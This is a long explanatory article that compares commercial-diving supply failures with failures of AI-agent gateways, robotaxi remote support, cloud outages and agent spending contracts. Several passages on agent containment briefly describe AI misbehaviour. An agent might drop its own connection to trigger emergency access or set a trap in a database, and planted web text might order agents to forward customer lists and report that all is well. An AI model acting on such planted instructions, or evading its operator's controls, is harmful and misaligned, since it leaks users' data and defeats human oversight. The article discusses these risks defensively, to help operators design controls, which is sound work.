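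A second gateway helps only if one fault can't stop both. Two gateways that read the same settings file could both fail because of one bad entry, just as one faulty module can block both of a ship's data buses.

An agent that can make many changes before anyone checks them also needs a larger reserve, just as a diver on a longer line needs more bailout gas. If the agent may have *m* unfinished changes at once, and finishing or reversing each takes up to *c* calls, the operator would hold back *mc* calls and stop all new work when only those remain. With five unfinished changes and 20 calls for each, the reserve is 100 calls. Allowing only two unfinished changes would cut it to 40, much as a crew can shorten the umbilical to suit the bailout cylinder.

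Like the rule for bailout gas, this estimate works only if the way back still exists. If the failure that closed the gateway also destroyed the old server, no number of calls will restore it.

A diver can do little with bailout gas except breathe it on the way to safety, but an agent could use its reserve calls for anything its tools allow. If the agent can make these calls while the operator's line is closed, the operator no longer controls its whole supply. The operator can reduce this risk by tying the reserve to a credential that permits only the steps needed to finish or reverse the open changes and that expires soon afterwards.

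## Blocked and contaminated air: two fatal supply failures

When Chris Lemons's umbilical broke, he lost his gas, light and voice link at the same moment and knew what had happened. But divers have died while their lines were still attached at both ends. In the German part of the North Sea in 2010, a heavy pipe squeezed a diver's air hose shut. In an American case that inspectors opened in January 1991, two divers breathed engine exhaust through hoses that were working normally.

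### A squeezed hose at 41 metres

The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's *Maersk Tender Fatal diving accident on 24 July 2010* (2011) reconstructs the North Sea accident almost second by second from the divers' helmet cameras. A Swedish diving company was preparing the seabed beside a wind farm's transformer platform. One diver, aged 27, was alone on the bottom at about 41 metres, positioning a dredger pipe, a 20-metre iron tube that hung from the ship's crane. Two steel girders hung from the pipe on shackles, leaving a gap of 6 or 7 centimetres. The company had planned to use a remotely operated vehicle for this job, and nobody wrote a new risk assessment when a diver took it over. The existing assessment listed only one danger to umbilicals, the ship's thrusters.

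On his way back to the diving basket, the diver followed his umbilical over the pipe and then under it. The investigators think the umbilical caught in the gap when the crane lowered the pipe behind him. He got into the basket, closed its door and began helping the crew haul in the slack. When the line stuck, the supervisor sent him back out to free it. By then the hauling had pulled the loop tight. Within about 40 seconds he was gasping for air, and he spoke for the last time a little over a minute later.

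He had three other supplies, and the company regarded them as proof that it had considered his safety.

The diver's bailout bottle, which he had checked before the dive and which should have lasted five to ten minutes, was empty. The investigators could not be certain why. They suspected the air panel on the ship, which delivered 12 to 14 bar, below the 15.2 to 17.6 bar that the company cited as recommended for that depth. The diver had asked for more air twice, some seven minutes before the emergency, and a colleague who dived earlier that afternoon had also been short of air. The diver may have opened the bailout valve to get more air, or he may have opened it by mistake, because its knob sits very close to the one that lets extra air into the helmet. With the bailout valve open, a helmet draws on whichever source has the higher pressure, so if the surface supply was weak, he could have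 emptied the bottle while he thought he was still breathing from the hose.

He could also have breathed from the pneumofathometer, the narrow hose that measures depth. To do this, a diver has to push the open end under the helmet's neck seal while the supervisor opens the supply fully. The investigators did not consider this a reliable emergency supply for his type of helmet. The hose also ran in the same bundle as the main hose, so the loop may have squeezed it too.

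The last supply was a 50-litre bottle in the basket, which also had a hose to push under the neck seal. He had been standing next to it a minute earlier and was now 10 to 12 metres away.

All three backups required the diver to act deliberately, and he was in poor condition to do so. At that depth, the nitrogen in compressed air affects the mind much as alcohol does, and carbon dioxide was probably building up in his body. He was still gripping a locking pin he had taken out of the umbilical, although the supervisor had told him to let go of it.

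The supervisor kept telling him that he had air. The mistake was understandable because a panel gauge measures pressure on the ship's side of a blockage, where pressure was still high. The supervisor told him to go on bailout and then urged him to use the pneumofathometer, but by then the diver had stopped answering.

The standby diver needed nearly nine minutes to get dressed, descend and come within sight of his colleague. Somebody had swapped the microphone and earphone wires in the standby diver's helmet, so the supervisor misheard one request after another. On the supervisor's orders, the standby diver spent another ten minutes on the trapped umbilical before he reached his colleague. He complained repeatedly that he was getting no air. The supervisor told him he had plenty, but the diver used about 600 litres of his bailout gas during the rescue. The investigators concluded that a fault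 in the panel had intermittently left the divers short of air, though they never found the fault. Air from a random selection of the ship's bottles was clean.

Nobody carried out an autopsy, so the exact cause of death is unknown, and the investigators could not say whether a quicker rescue would have saved him. IMCA referred its members to the findings in *Fatal diving incident* (2011).

Working bailout gas might not have been enough either. IMCA's *Trapped diver umbilical incident resulting in diver fatality* (2009) describes a fatal dive to 56 metres. The diver's umbilical snagged on the seabed, probably because the barge above had moved, and his gas stopped. He switched to bailout and got back to the wet bell, an open-bottomed refuge with its own gas. The standby diver found him there, apparently trying to put the bell's pneumofathometer hose into his helmet.

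### Exhaust in the air supply

The American case comes from a one-paragraph Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) record, *Commercial divers die of carbon monoxide inhalation*. Two divers were gathering sea urchins at 60 feet (18 metres) using hookah gear, a light form of surface supply in which a long hose runs from a compressor to a mouthpiece. The compressor's air intake was 26 inches (66 centimetres) from the exhaust of a running petrol engine, and there was no wind to carry the fumes away. The compressor had no suitable alarm, and its manufacturer said it "should not be used to supply breathing quality air." Autopsies attributed both deaths to carbon monoxide.

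Carbon monoxide takes the place of oxygen on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It binds about 250 times as readily, according to DAN's *Carbon Monoxide Analyzer*, an article from a divers' safety organisation. The OSHA inspector measured up to 200 parts per million (ppm) in the system, and air contains about 210,000 ppm of oxygen. The ratio of haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide to haemoglobin carrying oxygen would therefore settle at roughly

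250 × 200/210,000 ≈ 0.24,

which means that carbon monoxide would occupy about a fifth of the total. Depth makes little difference to this, because it raises the pressure of both gases equally. A fifth usually gives a healthy adult a headache and is seldom fatal. The divers had probably breathed air a good deal worse than the inspector's sample.

Carbon monoxide has no smell, but a diver may notice something else in the exhaust. One diver, writing for DAN, recognised an oily taste, got out early and had only a splitting headache. A poisoned diver gets worse on the way up. DAN's *Carbon Monoxide in Breathing Air* explains that at depth, extra oxygen dissolves directly in the blood and makes up for some of what the haemoglobin can't carry. During the ascent this oxygen falls quickly, while the carbon monoxide stays for hours.

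Divers may also blame themselves for the symptoms. In a near-miss that IMCA reported in 2017, two divers at 92 metres were breathing recycled gas, and a saturated filter had stopped removing carbon dioxide from it. One struggled to climb back to the bell and blamed his fitness. When he later asked about the gas, the supervisor checked and told him it was fine. The analyser was wrongly calibrated and was showing a fault code that nobody recognised. Both divers recovered after the supervisor switched them to another supply.

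### Four kinds of failure and the rules for them

| Failure | What the diver notices | What the surface crew sees | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severed line | Gas stops; voice and light may go too | Pressure in the line falls | Non-return valve at the helmet; bailout gas |
| Blocked line | Breathing gets harder, then impossible; voice may still work | Normal pressure at the panel | Bailout gas; a second diver tending the line; kink-resistant hose |
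| Contaminated supply | A taste, headache or breathlessness, or nothing | Nothing, unless an analyser looks for that contaminant | Clean intake; monitor with an alarm; a separately filled supply |
| Common-cause failure | The backup fails as well, or several divers are in trouble | Several faults at once, or one that explains them all | Separate sources, panels and routes |

A common-cause failure, in which one event disables supplies meant to back each other up, can take any of the other three forms. For example, the two urchin divers got their air from the same compressor, so neither had clean air to share.

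Divers sometimes sever the line themselves. OSHA's 1994 record *Employee drowns during diving test for job* describes an applicant who became tangled in kelp and reportedly cut his own air line while trying to get free.

IMCA's code of practice for offshore diving covers these failures with a general rule that the failure of a single component should not lead to a dangerous situation. IMCA expects the contractor to check this through a formal risk assessment of the whole diving system. The code applies the same idea to severed lines. If one diver's hose is cut, no other diver must lose gas, and the rule explicitly includes the standby diver.

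IMCA's *DESIGN for Surface Orientated (Air) Diving Systems* (2014), an audit checklist, requires a primary air source and an independent secondary source for one working diver, and the bailout bottle doesn't count as the secondary. Two working divers need at least three sources between them. The standby diver's primary source must be separate from all of these, but the standby's secondary source may be shared if it is protected against faults elsewhere.

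A second air source on the ship feeds the same hose, so it helps if the compressor stops but not if the hose is blocked. It helps against contamination only if its air is clean, and cylinders that the same compressor filled beside the same engine may be contaminated too.

The analyser that the code requires on each diver's line measures only oxygen. The code recommends only that contractors consider monitoring carbon monoxide, and IMCA's list of later revisions mentions no change to this. An oxygen analyser would probably have missed the exhaust that killed the urchin divers. If the exhaust contained 2% carbon monoxide, one part exhaust in a hundred parts of breathing air would bring carbon monoxide to 200 ppm while lowering the oxygen reading by only about 0.2 percentage points. The breathing-air standard in *Diver's breathing gas standard* (2020) allows oxygen to vary by one percentage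 point either way but limits carbon monoxide to 5 ppm.

The US limit for carbon monoxide in divers' air is 20 ppm. eCFR's *§ 1910.430 Equipment* also requires employers to keep compressor intakes away from exhaust and to test the air every six months. A test every six months can't detect fumes that reach the intake only when the wind drops. OSHAcademy, a safety training site, recommends a carbon monoxide monitor with an alarm wherever a compressor feeds divers directly and an engine drives it or runs nearby. Such a monitor would have addressed the hazard in the OSHA case much more directly than periodic testing.

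### How much a second supply helps

Suppose that each of two supplies fails on one dive in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same dive once in 10,000 dives. Now suppose that a tenth of each supply's failures come from a cause that disables both. If *p* is the chance that one supply fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing both is about

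*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 dives in 10,000. The common cause accounts for 10 of the 11.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two supplies fail, per 10,000 dives | All of three supplies fail, per 10,000 dives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 |

The shares are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the common cause disables all three supplies. Under these assumptions, a contractor with two supplies and a 10% share gains very little by buying a third supply. Finding and removing most of the common causes would cut the risk to about a fifth of its original level.

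The Maersk Tender diver's three backups show that counting backups can be misleading. All three depended on the diver himself, who was confused, had a pin in his hand, and had nobody on the bottom to help him. If the backups had been independent, all three would have failed together in only one emergency in 1,000, even if each failed in one out of ten.

### Failed gateways and false tool results

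An operator who runs 200 AI agents through one gateway has created a single point of failure. Suppose each agent is without its supply 1% of the time. If the agents fail independently, about two are down at any moment, and a person or two can take over their work. If the gateway causes all the failures, the average is still two, but all 200 agents stop together 1% of the time, leaving up to 200 unfinished jobs for staff who can cover only about two.

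A second model provider won't help an agent if traffic to both providers goes through the failed gateway, just as a second bank of cylinders can't get air past a pinched hose. Any program that supervises the agents or cleans up after them also needs its own route. Otherwise it loses its supply when the operator most needs it, much as the standby diver ran short of air during a rescue.

A gateway can also stay open and deliver false tool results or instructions. A stock database may return last month's figures, or someone may plant text on a web page telling any agent that reads it to forward a customer list. The agent's calls succeed, its spending looks normal, and the gateway passes everything on because nothing has exceeded a limit. The operator's power to cut the supply doesn't help until someone detects the problem. If the agent makes ten changes a minute and a person checks the results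 once an hour, it could make 600 changes based on false information before anyone closes the gateway. Closing it would prevent further changes but wouldn't undo those already made.

Detection therefore needs its own equipment, and the operator has to choose what it measures. Checking only the format of tool results has the same limitation as the oxygen analyser, because a false stock figure in the right format passes. The operator could compare a sample of results with a source that doesn't draw on the same data, or regularly ask the tool a question with a known answer. These checks should run from the agent's end of the line, because a result may be correct when it leaves the database and wrong by the time the agent reads it. Unlike engine exhaust, an attacker may adapt to the checks by learning which questions are tests and answering those truthfully.

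If an agent reports that something looks wrong, the operator should test the line before assuming the agent is mistaken. The supervisor in the North Sea believed his gauges over two divers who told him they had no air. But an agent's silence is weak evidence that its supply is clean. Carbon monoxide dulls the judgement a diver needs to notice it, and planted instructions similarly act on the model that would have to report them. They can even include an order to report that all is well.

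## Robotaxis and cloud services that lost their remote support

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can cross a junction when its traffic lights are out, but in some cases they first send a query to a remote worker and wait for the answer. That evening they sent so many queries that the answers came late, and some of the waiting taxis blocked the street.

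Waymo said its cars could still reach remote support, but the staff could not keep up. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A dive crew avoids this problem by giving each diver a tender.

### What the cars can do alone

The onboard driving software controls the car throughout, including the steering, and sends a question to a remote assistant when a situation is ambiguous. The assistant answers or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and the software can reject the suggestion.

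In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, including what happens when the connection fails. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if a truck got no answer, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo similarly replied that if a car lost its connection, it would drive on until it found a suitable place to pull over. Waymo added that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers.

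Waymo's plan covers a lost connection, but on 20 December the cars were connected and responses were slow. The letter defines latency as the time a message spends in transmission, which excludes the time a request waits for an available assistant. A car could therefore have very low latency and still be stopped at a junction for minutes.

### How the requests piled up

The fullest account is a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars treated dark junctions as four-way stops without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. A car that asks for confirmation waits for the answer, so some cars stayed where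 they were. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

Waymo had designed the confirmation rule for a smaller fleet. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a Waymo blog post published three days after the power cut, says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the driving software evidently handled most of them.

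A simple model shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose *N* cars share a team that can answer *m* requests a minute, and each car drives for *T* minutes between an answer and its next request. Once the team is answering without a break, each car gets an answer every *N*/*m* minutes, so its wait is about

*W* = *N*/*m* − *T* minutes.

If 400 cars share a support team that can answer 40 requests a minute, and each car sends a request every 20 minutes, the team is busy half the time. If dark traffic signals cut that interval to 2 minutes, each car waits about 8 minutes for every 2 it drives, and about 320 cars are stopped at any moment. Doubling the team would still leave a wait of 3 minutes. Lengthening the interval between requests to 10 minutes would remove the wait without new staff.

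These figures are invented because the real ones are not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

Waymo's changes mostly reduce the number of requests or catch a surge earlier. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals jump, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account, although the rule that made the cars wait was part of their design.

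The order in which staff answer requests may also matter. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a poor system for sorting requests can cause far longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. If ten cars are stuck in a line, answering the tenth doesn't help until the first one moves.

The alert and the blackout marking deal with power cuts, but Waymo's cars have since got stuck for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks show. Some ran out of power and needed a tow. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused service again in November, when several cars could not get through flooded streets.

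### Why stopping is not always safe

During the power cut, Waymo's cars in the affected area logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo cautions that the count includes stops in ordinary traffic. But a few badly placed cars can do a lot of harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car blocked it, and a fire engine crew that had to move another Waymo car at the burning substation. Stopped cars also blocked public transit vehicles in at least seven places.

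The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow answers to cars, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The surge that had stopped the cars therefore also delayed the people who needed to get them moved.

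Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Waymo had let trips in progress continue because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations, one of its managers told the hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cars without passengers also have to drive somewhere to get out of the way.

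A similar stoppage happened in China on 31 March 2026. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan after what the police called a "system failure". The cause was still under investigation at the time. GDN Online adds that the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

A "minimal risk condition" is the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. Smith argues that pausing in an active lane should not qualify. An operator could hold AI agents to the same standard, because a stopped agent may still block others. For example, many databases lock the records that a transaction is changing. If an agent's program hangs with a transaction open, other programs may have to wait for those records until a time limit or a person ends the transaction.

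When the connection drops completely, a database normally undoes the unfinished transaction by itself, but it can't undo a job that spans several systems. If an agent charges a customer's card and loses its supply before it creates the order, the customer has paid but has no order, and neither the bank nor the shop's database has any error to correct.

### An outage caused by a rate limiter

AI agents lose their supply fairly often. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page over about nine months. The part that failed in the outage of 2 June 2026 was a meter, which makes that outage especially relevant to metered access.

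OpenAI (2026) traced the failure to a new configuration that made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a shared system. This used up capacity that other services needed, including one that supports rate limiting, which counts requests against each customer's allowance. When that service became unhealthy, OpenAI's systems wrongly treated requests from its coding agent, Codex, as over the limit and refused them with a "too many requests" error code.

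The incident lasted from about 9:46 p.m. to 12:01 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI fixed the problem for Codex at about 10:35 p.m. with a temporary measure that stopped the false refusals while the rate-limiting service recovered. Other customers got slow responses, and some ChatGPT users could not log in.

A gateway that refuses every call when it can't check the budget would produce the same result. The error code makes the problem worse because it indicates the wrong cause. A program that receives "too many requests" will usually wait and try again, which makes sense if it has used up its allowance, but here waiting could not help until OpenAI's engineers stepped in. If the gateway used separate messages for "limit reached" and "budget check failed", an agent's operator could tell whether waiting may be enough or a rollback may be needed.

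OpenAI's write-up covers the errors and delays but not the jobs Codex was running. A coding agent working on a private copy of some files could probably have resumed where it stopped, but one in the middle of changing a live system might have left that system broken for 49 minutes.

### Four ways to respond

Because the safe state can change during a job, so can the best response to a lost supply.

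| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | The agent is reading, or working on a private copy | Locks stay in place; a job across several systems stays half done |
| Finish the current step | The step is short and needs nothing more from the model | The step may rest on false information, or leave the job at another bad point |
| Roll back | Every change so far has a tested reversal | Some acts have no reversal; another program may repeat the change |
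| Hand over to a person | The situation needs judgement and can wait | The person may be busy, slow or wrong |

An automated program can undo a successful rollback, so a rollback plan has to cover any program that might reapply the faulty change. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's engineers removed a faulty configuration and restored service by about 2:50 a.m. OpenAI (2026) explains that an automated deployment then put the same configuration back because a bug had kept the system from blocking it properly. The second disruption began at about 4:24 a.m. and lasted 34 minutes.

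A handover to a remote human failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights on and its stop arms out, and the car then drove past it. Nobody was hurt. Without the answer, the car would probably have stayed stopped, at least for a while. Human confirmation improves safety only if the person can see the scene well enough to judge it better than the software does.

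### Reserve autonomy

Three of the four responses may require the agent, or a program acting for it, to do something after the line has closed. The actions it is still allowed to take make up its reserve autonomy. Like a diver's bailout gas, this reserve works without the main line, so it loosens the operator's containment.

After the power cut, Waymo made its cars less dependent on human confirmation. When a region is marked as blacked out, the cars can cross more junctions where the traffic lights are out without waiting for a person to confirm. This makes them less likely to jam the streets, but a person is also less likely to catch a mistake the software makes at one of these junctions.

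An agent might have to split the address field in a shop's 400,000 customer records into street, town and postcode. It first makes the customer accounts read-only, so that nobody edits an address in the meantime. It then fills new columns in 40 batches of 10,000 records and leaves the old addresses untouched. If the gateway fails after 20 batches, no data is at risk, but customers can't correct their addresses. If the agent then stops, either at once or after finishing the current batch, they can't do so until the outage ends.

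Before the job began, the operator had approved three rollback steps and stored them in the database, where the agent can't edit them:

1. Stop the copying job and block it from restarting.
2. Delete the new columns.
3. Make the accounts editable again.

The agent's wrapper holds a credential that permits only these steps, once each and in this order. It can't be used to read an address or change the wording of a command. A monitor next to the database activates the credential when the gateway has been silent for a minute, and the database stops accepting it ten minutes later by its own clock. The rollback took four minutes in a trial, so the wrapper has to start it within six minutes of activation.

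The model takes no part in this, because its calls would have to pass through the gateway, which is down. This helps containment, since a fixed list of commands leaves the model nothing to plan, but the wrapper can't handle unexpected problems. If another program has started to use the new columns and the second step fails, the wrapper stops and the monitor calls a person, who needs a separate way into the database.

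The operator gives up a little control. For ten minutes the database accepts commands that didn't come through the gateway, and in the worst case the agent throws away 20 good batches. The agent can do this only if the monitor activates the credential. The monitor has to check the gateway itself because, if it relied on the agent's report, the agent could drop its own connection and declare an emergency.

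The reserve becomes much riskier if it includes model calls from a second provider. The agent could then handle surprises, but it could also make new plans with whatever tools it still had, while nobody could stop it through the usual line. A longer reserve has a similar problem. The outage on 23 July 2026 took almost seven hours to clear (OpenAI, 2026), and a reserve that kept an agent working throughout would amount to a second supply outside the operator's control. In this example, ten minutes is enough to reach a safe state, and the rest of the job can wait.

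There is little evidence yet on how well agents handle such recoveries. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), surveys research on agents that help run networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act without approval. They propose that operators tie each level of authority to a set of permitted tools, checks that the agent can't bypass, a budget and a duty to roll back. Under that scheme, the address-splitting agent's reserve is a separate, very low level of authority, with three permitted commands and no reading tools.

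A deliberate shutdown is harder to handle than an outage, because the wrapper may be unable to distinguish it from a failed gateway. This hardly matters for the three rollback steps, since an operator who stops the job halfway would probably want them to run anyway. An operator who suspects that the agent has set a trap in the database can revoke the credential there over a separate connection. If that connection is also down, the operator has to wait up to ten minutes for the credential to expire.

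## Agent Contracts: spending limits enforced from outside the agent

An operator may also deliberately cut off an agent's supply because the agent has used up its allowance. Ye and Tan (2026) propose a formal scheme for this in *Agent Contracts*. They start with the example of a research system whose engineers had set no budget or stopping condition. In late 2025, two of its four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days before anyone noticed.

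*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The worst cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the catalogue shows that overruns keep happening but not how common they are.

### The seven parts of a contract

Ye and Tan borrow the idea of a contract from the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which programs bid for tasks. Their own contracts settle how much an agent may use on a task, whoever does it. They write a contract as

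*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ).

The examples below are for an agent that reviews changes to code.

| Part | What the operator specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *I*, input | What the agent receives | A repository and the number of a proposed change |
| *O*, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A summary, a list of issues and a verdict, with at least 80% of issues correctly identified |
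| *S*, skills | The tools and abilities the agent may use | Reading code and running tests, but not merging the change |
| *R*, resources | A ceiling on each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, $5 |
| *T*, time | A start time and a maximum duration | 30 minutes from activation |
| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions, and the score that counts as success | Every changed file reviewed; tests run |
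| Ψ, termination | Events that end the contract whether or not the job is done | A limit reached, a cancellation, an unrecoverable error |

Each resource *i* has its own budget *b*ᵢ, and the agent's consumption up to time *t* must satisfy

*c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*.

Reaching any one limit ends the contract, so an agent can't exchange unused tokens for extra web searches. The monitor calculates the percentage used of each resource and of the agent's time, and the highest one shows how close the agent is to being stopped. An agent that has used 75% of its tokens, half its searches and 90% of its time is at 90%.

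A contract starts in a drafted state, becomes active, and ends in one of four states. It is fulfilled if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits, violated if the agent reaches a resource limit first, expired if time runs out, and terminated if someone cancels it. If an agent's last call finishes the job but exceeds the token limit, the contract counts as violated even though the operator has a usable result.

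Ye and Tan use the end state to release resources and to keep a record for auditors. They don't specify what should happen to half-finished work, so an operator whose agent changes live systems would have to add rollback steps.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent may hand parts of its job to sub-agents, each with a contract of its own. The rule is that the sub-agents' budgets can't add up to more than the parent's. Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. If the parent has *B* tokens and keeps a reserve *B*ᵣ, a sub-agent whose task has weight *w*ⱼ gets

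*b*ⱼ = (*B* − *B*ᵣ) × *w*ⱼ / (sum of all the weights).

Suppose the parent has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10% in reserve. That leaves 90,000 for a researcher, an analyst and a writer. An equal split would give each of them 30,000. If the operator expects the research to take the most work and sets the weights at 4, 3 and 2, the limits are as follows:

| Sub-agent | Limit | Used in an ordinary run | Used if the researcher overruns |
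|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 40,000 | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| Analyst | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Writer | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 90,000 | 78,000 | 106,000 |

In the ordinary run, the researcher finishes with 12,000 tokens unused. These tokens are pooled with the reserve, leaving 22,000 for either of the other agents if it runs short.

The overrun in the last column matches one from Ye and Tan's trials, in which an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. In the table, that overrun of 16,000 uses up the whole reserve and another 6,000 tokens. The limits still add up to 90,000, so the operator has followed the rule on budgets, but the sub-agents together have used more than the parent had. If they work one after another, the operator can take the missing 6,000 from the analyst and the writer before they start, but it may be too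 late to do that if they all run at once.

### Telling the agent and halting the agent

Ye and Tan distinguish two ways to enforce a limit. In soft enforcement, the operator puts the budget and the amount used so far into the agent's instructions and relies on the agent to economise, like a scuba diver with a gauge. In hard enforcement, a monitor outside the agent counts what it consumes and halts it at the limit, whether or not the agent cooperates.

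Soft enforcement is unreliable on its own. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units, and tools that cost 5 to 50 units a call. They told the agents every price and kept them informed of their spending. GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on 32.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%. Without any cost information, the figures were 65.5% and 75.3%, so the prompts did help. Every method that blocked unaffordable calls from outside eliminated overspending, which is easy when the price of each call is known.

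The same team's planner combines the two approaches. Before each call, it estimates what the rest of the agent's plan will cost. If the total exceeds the budget, it blocks the call and shows the agent the plan. With the planner, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of the tasks within budget, compared with 30.9% with only the prompts.

An agent that is shown its remaining budget may also spend more and get better results. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search the web for obscure facts. With a limit of 100 searches, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically made only about 14 and answered 12.6% of questions correctly. The researchers added a budget tracker, a few lines after each tool result that show how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. With the tracker and a limit of 10 searches, the agent answered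 12.8% correctly and cost 31.3% less than the untracked agent with 100. It cost more than an untracked agent that was also limited to 10 searches (6.8 cents a question against 5.2), but that agent answered only 10.3% correctly.

Dividing one budget among several tasks is harder. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave six models contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used when it had no limit. The researchers used each model's results on single problems to work out the best way to divide that budget. The best division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. This is a demanding standard, because it relies on knowing in advance which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each one takes.

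An equal split of the budget needs no such knowledge. With the larger budget and no tools, it would have beaten at least three of the six models, although the researchers counted a problem as solved if any recorded attempt had succeeded within that problem's share of the budget. Without tools, the models also did worse on the last problem than on the first, even though the order was random. On the smaller budget, agents with tools most often missed solvable problems because they had spent too much on others, while on the larger budget they more often gave up partway.

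An agent that delegates does the same kind of rationing when it divides its budget among sub-agents. An operator who knows the job well may do better to set the sub-agents' limits in advance. Equal shares aren't a safe default, since on the smaller budget one model's share was 6 to 47 tokens per problem.

### Why the halt comes late

Even under hard enforcement, an agent could reach 56,000 tokens on a limit of 40,000, because the provider reports a call's token use only after the call returns. A monitor that waits for this report can refuse the next call but can't undo the one that exceeded the limit. The overrun can be almost as large as the final call, which tends to be the largest because the wrapper resends the whole transcript each time.

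Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript at every step. Counting only what the model reads, it has used 35,000 tokens after seven calls, which is below a limit of 40,000. The eighth call reads 9,000 more, and the monitor halts the agent at 44,000. In Ye and Tan's trial, the overrun was 16,000 tokens, so the agent's last step before the halt must have used at least that many.

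The operator can't know a call's exact cost in advance but can usually work out the most it could cost. The length of the request is known, and the operator can cap the length of the reply. Before the call, the gateway reserves

*q* = tokens in the request + maximum tokens in the reply

and refuses the call if *q* would take the total over the limit. Afterwards it returns whatever the call didn't use. With replies capped at 1,000 tokens, the gateway in the example would refuse the eighth call, because 35,000 + 10,000 is over the limit. The agent would stop 5,000 tokens short instead of 4,000 over.

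Khan tested this on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a cap of two cents. Five common setups, which either counted steps or checked the cost after each call, went over the cap in all 30 runs. A program that reserved the cost before each call never did. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and are closer to one observation per setup than to 30. But the program also stayed within its cap in another 160 runs, most with the randomness on. Khan also found that the Agent Contracts software stayed within the cap when it checked the estimated cost before every call.

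Several agents sharing one budget can overrun it even if each checks the balance first. In another of Khan's tests, three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units, and each call used 23. All three checked the balance before any had recorded its use, so all three ran and used 69 units. The program prevented this by making each sub-agent reserve units before the next could check, but then only one of the three could run. It had to reserve 31 units for each call, since it couldn't know that 23 would be enough, and two reservations would have exceeded the cap.

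For safety, then, an operator has to set aside money that the agent mostly won't spend. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. The method also fails with some reasoning models, because their providers charge for hidden reasoning that the cap on the reply doesn't cover.

### What the experiments found

Ye and Tan's largest experiment used 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 medium. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. Each pair attempted every problem twice. Under contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on its budget. Without a contract, it had no token limit and up to six rounds.

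| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Mean model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

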